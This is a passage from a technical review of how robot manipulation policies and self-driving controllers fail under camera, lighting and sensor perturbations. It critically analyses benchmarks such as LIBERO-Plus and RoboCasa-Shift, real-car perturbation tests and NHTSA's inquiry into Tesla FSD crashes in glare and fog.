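| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 71.8 |

The average success rate of the ten policies fell from 90.6% to 28.5% with a changed camera and to 30.5% with a changed starting pose. Fei and colleagues call the perturbations modest, but that is hard to accept for a camera at twice its usual distance. Scores on the unchanged tasks predicted these results poorly. UniVLA beat π0-fast by almost ten points on the unchanged tasks but solved 4.3% of the tasks with a changed camera, compared with 66.4% for π0-fast.

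OpenVLA-OFT's score of 59.7% under changed camera viewpoints depends heavily on a second camera on the robot's wrist, which the benchmark leaves unchanged. A version without this camera scored 16.8%. The 59.7% therefore does not show that the network can handle a new viewpoint.

Rewriting the instruction did comparatively little harm because a policy that ignores its instructions is robust to changes in them, much as a network that always outputs zero is locally robust. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, because the robot usually still went for the original object. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes similar behaviour on a related benchmark, where the robot turned the stove on in both recorded failures on "turn off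 the stove".

*LIBERO-Plus* also has five difficulty levels, based on how many of four reference policies solve a task, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. By construction, the average success rate of those policies therefore falls by 25 percentage points per level, from 100% to 0%. The levels don't measure how far a scene has changed, so this decline doesn't show how quickly performance drops as a camera moves away.

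Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and consistently found fewer successes than they would expect if the effects were independent. For example, if one change leaves 80% of the usual successes and another leaves 60%, independent effects would leave 48% when both are applied. Scores for single changes are therefore too optimistic a guide to performance when several conditions change at once, such as when the light is dim and the camera has been moved.

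### Images that arrive late or disagree

In *LIBERO-Plus*, the camera still delivers a current image at every step. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) adds disturbances to the stream of images during the run. One group is camera staleness, in which one camera's images arrive late, freeze, or repeat an earlier part of the run while the other camera stays current. If all images are k steps late, the controller computes

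u(t) = π(g(x(t−k), e)).

Every image is genuine, so a test of single images would find nothing wrong.

The taxiing aircraft shows why acting on old images is dangerous. Suppose the controller removes half of the offset it sees at each step, so that d(t+1) = d(t) − 0.5 d(t−k), where k is the age of the image in steps. With images one or two steps old, the aircraft settles on the centreline. With images three steps old, it keeps correcting an offset it has already corrected, and swings wider each time. A slower controller that removes a tenth of the offset tolerates a delay of 15 steps but not 16.

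The researchers tested three vision-language-action policies and three world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop. The table shows success rates in per cent when one camera's images are stale and when the policy has only one camera left.

| Policy | Undisturbed | Fixed camera stale | Wrist camera stale | Fixed camera only | Wrist camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
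| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 37.2 | 10.9 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 | 7.6 | 48.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 21.4 | 19.7 | 2.2 | 43.3 |
| FastWAM | 98.8 | 21.7 | 12.4 | 0.6 | 19.7 |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0 | 55.8 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| LaWAM | 98.5 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 | 0.9 |

FastWAM did better with stale images from the fixed camera than with none. The missing-camera results need some caution, since some tests replaced the missing view with a constant image or a copy of the other view. The policy may have failed there because the input was strange rather than because it lacked information.

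In other runs, the two camera views were inconsistent. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 46.5% of runs when the views differed on an object's position, and in 76.7% when they differed on the number of objects, which a policy can get wrong and still reach the right place.

High success under perturbation can indicate a flaw in the policy. When the target object was hidden from view, success rates stayed between 81% and 93%, which suggests that the policies had memorised where objects usually are. Tests with an extra object in the scene support this. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 92.8% of runs when the extra object had the target's colour, but in 4.3% when it was in the target's usual position.

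Four of the disturbances were repeated on a real Franka arm, with ten runs for each combination of policy, task and condition. With another object in the target's usual place, π0.5's success rate fell from 100% to 10% on a pick-and-place task and to 0% on a simpler moving task. Delaying the fixed camera's images by one planning cycle reduced it to 20% on the first task and had no effect on the second. The harm from a delay evidently depends on how much the robot has to correct its motion along the way.

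### The same run with and without a disturbance

If disturbed and undisturbed runs start from different scenes, part of the difference in their results may be due to chance. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each disturbed run with an undisturbed one that has the same objects, starting state and random seed for the policy. It also divides each task into two or three milestones, which the simulator checks in order, and records the first one the robot misses.

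Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the policy GR00T N1.5 on long kitchen tasks such as washing lettuce. From 16 candidate tasks, they kept the four in which the policy succeeded in at least 12 of 20 undisturbed runs. They fixed the strength of each disturbance beforehand, without looking at the policy's performance, which avoids the circularity of the difficulty levels in *LIBERO-Plus*. They ran 1,040 simulations, and the undisturbed success rate was 73.8%. Each row below compares 80 pairs.

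| Disturbance | Change in success (points) | Success became failure | Failure became success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 60% | +2.5 | 5 | 7 |
| Light at 40% | −2.5 | 10 | 8 |
| Camera turned by up to 2° | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Camera turned by up to 6° | −18.8 | 21 | 6 |
| Camera turned by up to 10° | −13.8 | 18 | 7 |
| Weakest blur | −18.8 | 22 | 7 |
| Strongest blur | −73.8 | 59 | 0 |

Turning the camera by up to 2° changed the outcome of eight runs, although the success rate stayed the same. Wang, Liu and colleagues take such cases as evidence that an average can hide sensitivity. It can, but a new random seed might also change individual outcomes without changing the average. If every run had the same 73.8% chance of success, repeating the 80 undisturbed runs with new seeds would change about 31 outcomes. The study doesn't report that comparison, so it's unclear whether eight changes are more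 than new seeds alone would cause. The policy succeeded in four more runs at 10° than at 6°, a difference that may also mean little.

The milestones add information that a success rate lacks. The weakest blur and the 6° camera turn each lowered the success rate by 18.8 points. Among the runs that these disturbances turned into failures, the robot missed the first milestone in 36.4% of cases under blur and 19.0% under the camera turn. Under the strongest blur, it missed the first milestone in all 59 such runs. An engineer would look for the cause of the blur failures in how the robot finds and approaches objects, and for the cause of the camera-turn failures more often in later steps. However, the trouble may begin before the first missed milestone, since a poor grasp may cause a drop much later.

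These results come from one policy in simulation. Two other policies succeeded in only one and two of 40 undisturbed runs, too few to make testing them with disturbances worthwhile.

### Averages over a fixed list

The main reason to use a fixed list of tasks is to test every policy on the same scenes, which a search tailored to each policy would not do. But the overall score depends on how many tasks of each kind the list contains. In *LIBERO-Plus*, 1,599 of the 10,030 tasks change the camera. On the full list, π0-fast scores 61.6% and OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera scores 55.8%. A factory with bolted-down cameras could reasonably leave out the camera tasks, and the order then reverses, with π0-fast at 60.9% and OpenVLA-OFT at 64.4%.

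A score on *LIBERO-Plus* also doesn't estimate how often a robot will fail in use. *LIBERO-Plus* started with 14,000 generated tasks and removed those that all or most policies could solve, to leave room for scores to improve. The remaining tasks are therefore not a representative sample of the conditions a robot would meet in a kitchen.

An average score also doesn't show how badly a policy can do in the worst case. OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6% on the full list but only 31.9% on the tasks with a changed starting pose. Its worst case could be lower still, because the list leaves out most possible poses and many combinations of pose, light and camera, and combinations do extra harm.

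The overall average in *LIBERO-VPro* also has a problem because it includes tests in which a policy may succeed by ignoring the images. Averaged over all 11 categories, LingBot-VA leads with 67.3% and OpenVLA-OFT is last with 56.4%. Over the six categories in which the researchers treat higher success as better, π0.5 leads with 54.6%, OpenVLA-OFT is no longer last, with 52.6%, and the gap between the best and worst policies shrinks from 11 points to four.

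Developers can also train on a benchmark's perturbations, or close variants of them. Fei and colleagues used their generator to make more than 20,000 runs for training, with settings that differed from those in the test, such as camera angles that differed by 5°. After training on these runs, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6% to 92.8% on the camera tasks, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% on tasks with changed starting poses, which the training set did not include. The improvement on the camera tasks would be useful in a robot whose camera may move, but it shows much less about how the policy would cope with a change that nobody had thought to generate.

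Developers are already trying to improve their scores on the list. *JevVLA* (2026) reports that a new way of adapting policies raised the success rate across all 10,030 tasks from 78.63% to 80.15%. Once developers choose methods by their scores on a list, later scores on it are a less independent test.

### Looking for failures that are not on the list

An adaptive search would use the results of earlier runs to choose the next scene, as falsification does for vehicles. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) comes close to this for robot arms. The policy tries the task repeatedly, a second component finds where progress stopped in each failed attempt, and further training makes those errors less likely. The failures depend on the policy, unlike those on a fixed list. But the aim is to improve the policy, and the method doesn't systematically search lighting, camera positions and other settings for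 the worst case.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to find harmful conditions without running the robot in them. They took images from the start of ordinary runs and told an image-editing model to change one thing, such as the lighting, or to add a person near the table. A second model checked whether the edit had worked. They then measured how far each edited image was from ordinary ones in the policy's own internal representation, and flagged it as an anomaly if the distance exceeded a threshold. The predicted success rate is simply

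1 − (share of edited images flagged as anomalies),

with the threshold chosen so that the formula gives the right answer for ordinary images.

More than 500 runs on real hardware tested the predictions, covering 12 conditions and two policies. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other, which is accurate enough to identify a serious weakness. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made hardly any difference, and the method correctly predicted which was worse. An error of 19 points is too large for deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to sell.

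The method uses only the first image of each episode and does not run the policy in closed loop. It probably works because a table at the wrong height looks wrong in every frame, so the first frame is representative. It could not predict the effect of a camera that freezes halfway through an episode. Majumdar and colleagues also chose the conditions themselves, so the method tests a given list with less effort but does not search for new conditions. Collecting new training data in the three conditions with the worst predicted performance raised success in those conditions by a factor of two to seven.

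### Testing inside a generated video

A video model can replace the simulator, as world models do for driving. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that such a model ranked policies correctly and reproduced the arm's movements well, but had trouble simulating realistic contact between the arm and objects.

Google DeepMind's robotics team tested this on a larger scale in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They compared simulated runs of eight versions of a policy in the video model Veo with more than 1,600 real runs. Under ordinary conditions, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates. For the best version, the team also edited the opening image to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to pick up, and rebuilt these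 scenes on a real table. The simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would do the most harm and the toys the least. Across the conditions, predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

*RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with real test results for eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, but it gave the video model movements recorded from each policy's real runs. The loop was open because the policy never responded to the generated images. If a robot had tried three times to grasp a cup, the recorded movements already included all three attempts.

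Predicted success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. If three policies succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of real runs and the simulator predicts 10%, 25% and 40%, the correlation is 1. Testers can't apply a standard correction, because the direction of the error varies. Veo's predictions were too low, while those in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were too high. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) likewise describes these simulators as useful mainly for ranking policies.

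Even the ranking may be wrong for a new policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may give inaccurate results for a policy that reaches new states or exploits an error in the simulator. Errors also build up when a model takes its own predicted images as input. *LIBERO-VPro* reports that LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%, and to 22.0% on the longest tasks, when its own predictions replaced the camera images after the first frame.

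These simulators are most useful for scenes that are too dangerous to set up in reality. The DeepMind team generated scenes with hazards such as a sharp knife, paired them with ambiguous requests, and looked for unsafe behaviour in the resulting videos. They then reproduced some of this behaviour on a real robot.

### A dimmed room

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, compared disturbances on a real robot arm. Software altered the live images from both cameras, and in one condition the researchers also dimmed the room lights. The policy, π0.5 fine-tuned on 193 demonstrations, had to put a cube in a box and a cup on a coaster. The last two columns show the results when a second network repaired the images before the policy received them.

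| Condition | Cube | Cup | Cube, repaired | Cup, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Synthetic low light | 10/10 | 8/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Switching between blur, noise and low light | 10/10 | – | 10/10 | – |
| Constant motion blur | 1/20 | 2/20 | 19/20 | 16/20 |
| Dimmed room with added noise | 0/20 | 0/20 | 18/20 | 15/20 |

The dimmed room was darker than the synthetic low-light images, so the results do not establish that real darkness is far worse than synthetic darkness. Average brightness in the room was between 15 and 19 out of 255, compared with about 128 in normal light. The synthetic version multiplied normal brightness by 0.28, which gives about 36. The added noise was of similar strength in both conditions, so it obscured more of the darker image. There were no runs in the dimmed room without added noise. The experiment does show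 that a policy can pass a low-light test and fail completely in a darker room. The weakest light in *RoboCasa-Shift*, at 40% of normal, was brighter than either condition.

The blur results fit the argument that lasting disturbances do more harm. Constant blur almost always caused failure. In the switching condition, the blur was slightly weaker and intermittent, with each disturbance lasting about 20 steps on average. The robot put the cube in the box every time, presumably because it could wait for a clearer view.

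Before running the robot, Fang and colleagues measured how much each disturbance changed the policy's planned movements on single recorded images. Rain, snow, haze, noise and compression raised the error in the joint angles by at most 8%, even at full strength. Strong blur and very low light more than doubled it. In this case, the single-image test identified two disturbances that could stop the robot. But the researchers also used it to choose which conditions to try on the arm, so they did not check whether rain or haze had as little effect in the closed loop.

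The robot failed differently in the two worst conditions. Under blur, it reached the object and opened and closed its gripper up to 13 times without grasping it. In the dimmed room, it barely approached the objects. With help from the repair network, which received the same poor images as the policy, the robot succeeded in 35 of 40 runs under blur and 33 of 40 in the dimmed room. The images therefore still contained enough information to do the task, but the policy had not learned to use it.

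## Tests on real vehicles and records from the road

Few researchers have deliberately disturbed a full-size car while it was driving itself, because a car that misses a bend can hit someone. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) did this on a public street, after measuring how the same disturbances affected the controller's output on recorded data. The stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues also compared missed frames with failed runs, but its car drove only in a simulator.

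### Three stages on one street

The car, a Volkswagen Passat, drove at 20 km/h along a 450-metre street with three bends, no lane markings, and parked cars that took up part of its lane. Either of two controllers could drive it. The first is a neural network that turns a camera image directly into a steering command, like the well-known 2016 design DAVE-2. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained this network on 292,000 images from 150 drives on the same street. The second controller uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. This controller groups the points into obstacles by a geometric rule and plans a path around them, without a neural network.

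The researchers took most of their 72 perturbations from existing toolkits, 41 for camera images and 31 for LiDAR. All of them are image corruptions, or the LiDAR equivalent, and not changes to the scene. The camera perturbations include noise, blur, synthetic weather and altered colours, each at five levels of severity. The tests had three stages:

1. The researchers applied every perturbation to a 128-second recording of a normal drive and compared the controller's output with and without it.
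2. They replayed the recording on the car's own computers to check whether the software could alter the data fast enough. The camera delivers 30 images per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each, and the LiDAR delivers five point clouds per second, which leaves 200.
3. They altered the live sensor data while the car drove. They began with the highest severity and tried lower ones only if the car failed.

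The second stage ruled out five camera perturbations, including synthetic fog (288 milliseconds per image) and rain (40 milliseconds). The study therefore has no camera drives in fog or rain, two of the most relevant kinds of weather, although it has drives with synthetic raindrops, snow, smoke and glare.

For LiDAR, one detailed snow model needed 36 seconds per point cloud. The researchers wrote faster substitutes, in which a point at distance d survives with probability

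e^(−αd).

With α = 0.05 per metre, 61% of the points 10 metres away remain, but only 8% of those 50 metres away. Distant objects therefore disappear first, as in real fog.

The study measures error on the recording as the mean squared difference between the steering commands with and without the perturbation. The commands appear to be steering-wheel angles in radians, since the study equates 3.14 with half a turn of the wheel. If so, an error of 0.10 corresponds to a typical deviation of 18° at the steering wheel, and an error of 0.80 to 51°.

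In the street tests, completion is the share of the route the car drives before it fails. Cross-track error is the car's average sideways distance from a band defined by three normal drives. Jitter is the average change from one steering command to the next. Cross-track error can be high while jitter is low, or the reverse, because a car can steer smoothly along the wrong path or jerkily along the right one.

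### Steering errors and finished drives

Lambertenghi and colleagues tested the 36 remaining camera perturbations while driving, and at the highest severity at least 15 of them made the car fail. The table shows some contrasting cases. In an erratic start, the steering swings so wildly that the drive cannot begin properly.

| Perturbation | Average error on the recording | Result at the highest severity | Highest severity at which the car finished |
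|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Erratic start | 1 |
| False colours | 1.76 | Collision | 2 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Understeer | 2 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Finished | 5 |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | Finished | 5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Oversteer | 2 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Oversteer | 4 |
| High-pass filtering | 0.10 | Collision | 4 |

High-pass filtering, which keeps fine detail and removes gradual changes in brightness, caused an average error of only 0.10, but at the highest severity the car crashed after 96% of the route. The car finished the route with raindrops, although they caused an error eight times as large.

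This contrast is the most striking in the table, but others are more reliable. The camera route began 70 metres into the 450-metre street, so the car had at most 15 metres left when it failed. The error from high-pass filtering also hardly changed with severity, and the car had no trouble at severity 4, so a second drive at severity 5 might have gone differently. The study made 119 drives at this stage, enough for only about one per combination of perturbation and severity.

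JPEG compression is a stronger example. Its error never exceeded 0.73, which is below the average for raindrops, but the car oversteered in all three drives at severities 3 to 5.

Very large errors did predict failure. Of the 36 perturbations that the researchers drove with, six had an average error above 1, and all six made the car fail at severities 3, 4 and 5. At least nine of the other 30 also caused a failure at the highest severity. A test on recordings can therefore identify some of the worst perturbations, but a low error doesn't show that a perturbation is harmless.

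Over all combinations of perturbation and severity, the rank correlation between the error and the failure rate was 0.56, where 1 would mean that both rank the combinations identically. Lambertenghi and colleagues also found that the five worst combinations on the recording and the five worst on the street had none in common. This probably means little, because with one drive per combination the failure rate is either 0 or 1, and about three dozen combinations tie for worst on the street. Even if the recording's five worst are all among them, five picked at random from 36 would include none of the recording's five 45% of the time.

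The link is weak partly because squared error ignores direction, so a steady pull to one side counts the same as swerving that cancels out. The recording also contains no images from the positions a disturbed car drifts into.

The harm an error does also depends on where it occurs. The failures clustered at a few points along the street. At one of them, just after a bend, the car had turned too little and begun to recover, but it still drifted into the parked cars. The same error might have done no harm on an empty stretch.

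Some finished drives were far from normal. Histogram equalisation, which spreads an image's brightness values over the full range, produced a jitter of 13.13, the highest of all, compared with 3.32 for raindrops. The cross-track errors are harder to interpret because the car averaged 1.11 metres from the reference band with raindrops, while the same network averaged 1.18 metres without any perturbation on a longer route in another part of the study.

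### Obstacles that flicker

Of the 20 LiDAR perturbations that were fast enough, only four let the car finish at the highest severity. On the recording, Lambertenghi and colleagues measured retention, the share of normally detected obstacles that the software still detects under perturbation. Two ways of thinning out the point cloud had almost the same average retention, 74% and 75%, but the car finished at the highest severity with one and collided at two of the three severities with the other. Impulse noise left retention at 96%, but the car failed at all three severities.

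Parked cars briefly vanished from the software's list of obstacles. In the drives that finished, the software detected vehicles within 5 metres of the car at least 94% of the time, but the planner kept changing its path, and the researchers suspect that even short gaps in detection were the cause. In the stop-sign study, by contrast, a tracker bridged gaps of up to five frames. Some of the failures at 96% retention might have happened anyway, so it would help to know how often the LiDAR controller fails on this street without any perturbation.

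### Real mud and real sunlight

To test whether corrupted images are useful for training, the researchers made one altered copy of every training image, with a random perturbation at a random severity, and retrained the camera network on the originals and the copies. They then drove the whole street with both the original and the retrained network, three times in each condition, under real disturbances.

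| Condition | Ordinary network, drives finished | Retrained network, drives finished |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Across the four difficult conditions, the retrained network finished all 12 drives and the ordinary one finished 1 of 12, a difference far too large to be chance. The results for any single condition are less certain because each network drove only three times in each. A network that finishes 40% of its drives on average would finish all three about 6% of the time. The retrained network was also trained on twice as many images, so a second comparison network, trained on extra unperturbed copies, would have shown how much of the gain came from the perturbations.

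The real disturbances were harsher than some of their synthetic counterparts. The ordinary network had finished its drive with the strongest synthetic raindrops, but with real ones it failed all three times, after 35% to 61% of the street. The comparison is not exact because the routes differed. For example, two of the three failures in sun glare happened within the first 14% of the street, before the shorter route began. Still, it would be unwise to treat a finished drive with synthetic raindrops as evidence that a car can handle rain.

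Training on a broad mixture of crude corruptions nevertheless helped this network with mud, which none of the 41 perturbations imitated closely. It is unknown whether training on small pixel changes would have helped as much on this street.

All of these results come from one car driving at 20 km/h on the street where the network had learned to drive. The researchers collected the training images in autumn and ran the tests in winter, when other cars were parked at the kerb, so the network could not simply repeat a memorised path. But they did not test it on a second street, where it might have failed even without perturbations.

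### From the simulator to a test track

The Passat study took its perturbations from a list. A falsification tool instead searches for failures in a simulator, and these are useful only if they also occur in reality. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do, using a Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car ran Apollo, open-source driving software whose neural networks detect obstacles in LiDAR data.

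In the test scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops halfway and then walks on. Three parameters vary: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 seconds). The specification requires the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The robustness value is therefore

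ρ = min over t of (distance(t) − 2.5).

The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a run with a negative ρ can be a collision, a near miss, or a pedestrian passing close to the car's side.

Fremont and colleagues built a copy of the site in a simulator and ran 1,294 cases, of which 2% violated the specification. They chose seven cases for the track: two that had failed (F), three safe ones with parameters close to those of failing cases (M), and two with only safe cases around them (S). A dummy on a motorised platform stood in for the pedestrian. Eight people spent half a day preparing the test, and 23 runs took most of the other half.

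| Case | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distances on the track (m) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

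The simulator predicted that eight runs would be unsafe. Five were, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. It also predicted that 15 runs would be safe, and 14 were. If the simulator had no predictive value, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. That figure is calculated as if the runs were independent, but repeated runs of the same case are not.

The exception, M3, had the second-largest distance of the seven cases in simulation. An engineer who looked only at its ρ would have thought it safer than S1. But cases with similar parameters had failed, and those failures were a better warning of M3's risk than the margin in a single simulated run.

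The 14 safe runs out of 15 don't show how many failures the simulator misses. About 26 cases were unsafe in simulation, and if five in eight of those are unsafe on the track, the search found about 16 real failures. If only 2% of the other 1,268 cases are unsafe on the track, which fifteen runs are far too few to rule out, the search missed another 25.

Several differences between the simulator and the track could explain the mismatches. The platform could not start by itself after a set delay, so someone watched a countdown and pressed a button. Errors in satellite positioning could shift the car's starting point. The simulated LiDAR returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers, which changed its timing.

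To separate out errors in timing, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the pedestrian's actual movements. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately. The largest difference between the simulated and real paths in each run was between 5 and 11, on a scale that counts a metre or a second as 1. The five repetitions also differed from one another by 1 to 4 on the same scale. The simulator is deterministic, so Apollo, or its connection to the simulator, doesn't always respond in the same way to the same situation.

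Fremont and colleagues also replayed the data from the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. In the run with the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another, it had wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, it had detected the pedestrian but kept switching between giving way and going first. Most of these failures involved no obvious perception error, so testing the detector alone would not have found them.

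The search changed only the pedestrian's timing, not the light or the weather. Its success on the track is evidence that a simulator can model a junction and a hesitant pedestrian well enough for this kind of search. Simulated images would need to be much more realistic to reveal a failure that depends on how low sunlight looks to a camera.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crash reports from customers' cars cover driving conditions that researchers did not choose. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain crashes that involve driving automation to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which uses only cameras to sense the road and steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises.

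NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the document that opened its inquiry, describes four crashes that happened after a car with FSD engaged entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

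In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must take this step before it can pursue a recall. By then the number of crashes had risen to nine, the number of deaths was still one, and the agency was examining six more crashes. NHTSA (2026) put the number of vehicles at 3,203,754.

The alleged defect also changed between 2024 and 2026. NHTSA first examined whether FSD reacts properly to reduced visibility, then whether it detects that its cameras are degraded and warns the driver. The agency's summary of the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD had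 lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The driver is part of this closed loop, so the timing of the alert matters. At 25 metres per second (56 mph), a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared travels about 90 metres before stopping. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in 3.6 seconds. If the alert comes later than 3.6 seconds before impact, braking alone can make the crash less severe but can't prevent it.

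Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to its detection of degraded cameras the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which vehicles.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and how often its check for degraded cameras raises false alarms or misses a problem. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what changes Tesla has made to avoid unnecessary braking in poor visibility. That last request involves a trade-off, because raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but makes the system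 miss more genuine cases.

The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September for eight of them, including the details of each crash. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the inquiry as under way and listed no recall from it.

An earlier inquiry did lead to a recall. In August 2021, the same regulator began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by warning lights, flares or cones. Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles in December 2023, according to Digital Trends, for the stated reason that Autopilot did too little to prevent misuse. Tesla disputed the agency's analysis but sent out an update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend Autopilot's steering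 for inattentive drivers. The listed changes concern the driver's attention, not the recognition of flares and cones. In April 2024, the regulator opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars had crashed too.

### From a crash to its cause

These records show that ordinary glare, fog and dust preceded car crashes on public roads without any attacker, which no simulator can establish. The late alerts are also direct evidence of a weakness in the system as sold. It's harder to show that reduced visibility caused a particular crash, because that requires knowing what would have happened to the same car in clear air.

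The nine crashes also don't give a failure rate, which depends on how many miles were driven in the same conditions. If glare is present in 20% of the crashes but only 5% of the miles driven with FSD, the crash rate in glare is nearly five times the rate elsewhere. If glare is present in 20% of the miles, the two rates are equal. The July request to Tesla covers monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so those figures alone won't show whether crashes are more frequent in glare. Even a fivefold difference could have other causes, such as commuter traffic when the sun is low.

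The count also depends on NHTSA's definitions. The agency includes a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it, so a crash would count even if the driver had taken control ten seconds before the impact and then made a mistake. The definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the car cannot clear, and the agency notes that wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. A failure on a wet road like the one in the Passat study might not qualify.

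Many failures leave no crash record because the driver steps in. Digital Trends mentions a driver who said that FSD did not slow down for a passing train at a railway crossing in fog, and that he swerved at the last moment. For a study of the controller, this is still a system-level failure.

Some crashes may also be missing. Of the nine, two came from Tesla, seven came from mandatory crash reports or the media, and none came from a complaint to NHTSA. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Senator Markey's office adds in a letter that an impact severe enough to destroy a car's data link may leave Tesla with no data at all, so the most severe crashes could be the most likely to go uncounted.

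Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports on two deaths in crashes where a Tesla with driver assistance engaged was stationary in a live traffic lane. Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the cause was a false detection, a deliberate safety stop, a mechanical fault or something else. The first three would each call for a different repair.

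Early accounts of a crash can also be wrong about whether the driver or the software was in control. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators had not confirmed from the car's data that FSD was active, and Digital Trends notes that nobody has established that a camera limitation contributed to the crash.

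The crash recordings could provide better evidence about causes. The July request covers video and vehicle data from each crash, as well as Tesla's assessment of whether a newer way of processing the camera signal would have improved detection. Tesla could replay the images through both versions of the software and compare when each first detects the vehicle ahead. Like the first stage of the Passat study, this replay would leave out the closed loop. It could show that the newer version would have detected the vehicle two seconds earlier, for example, but not whether the car would have stopped in time. Testing that requires reconstructing the scene, including the glare or dust, in a simulator or on a track.
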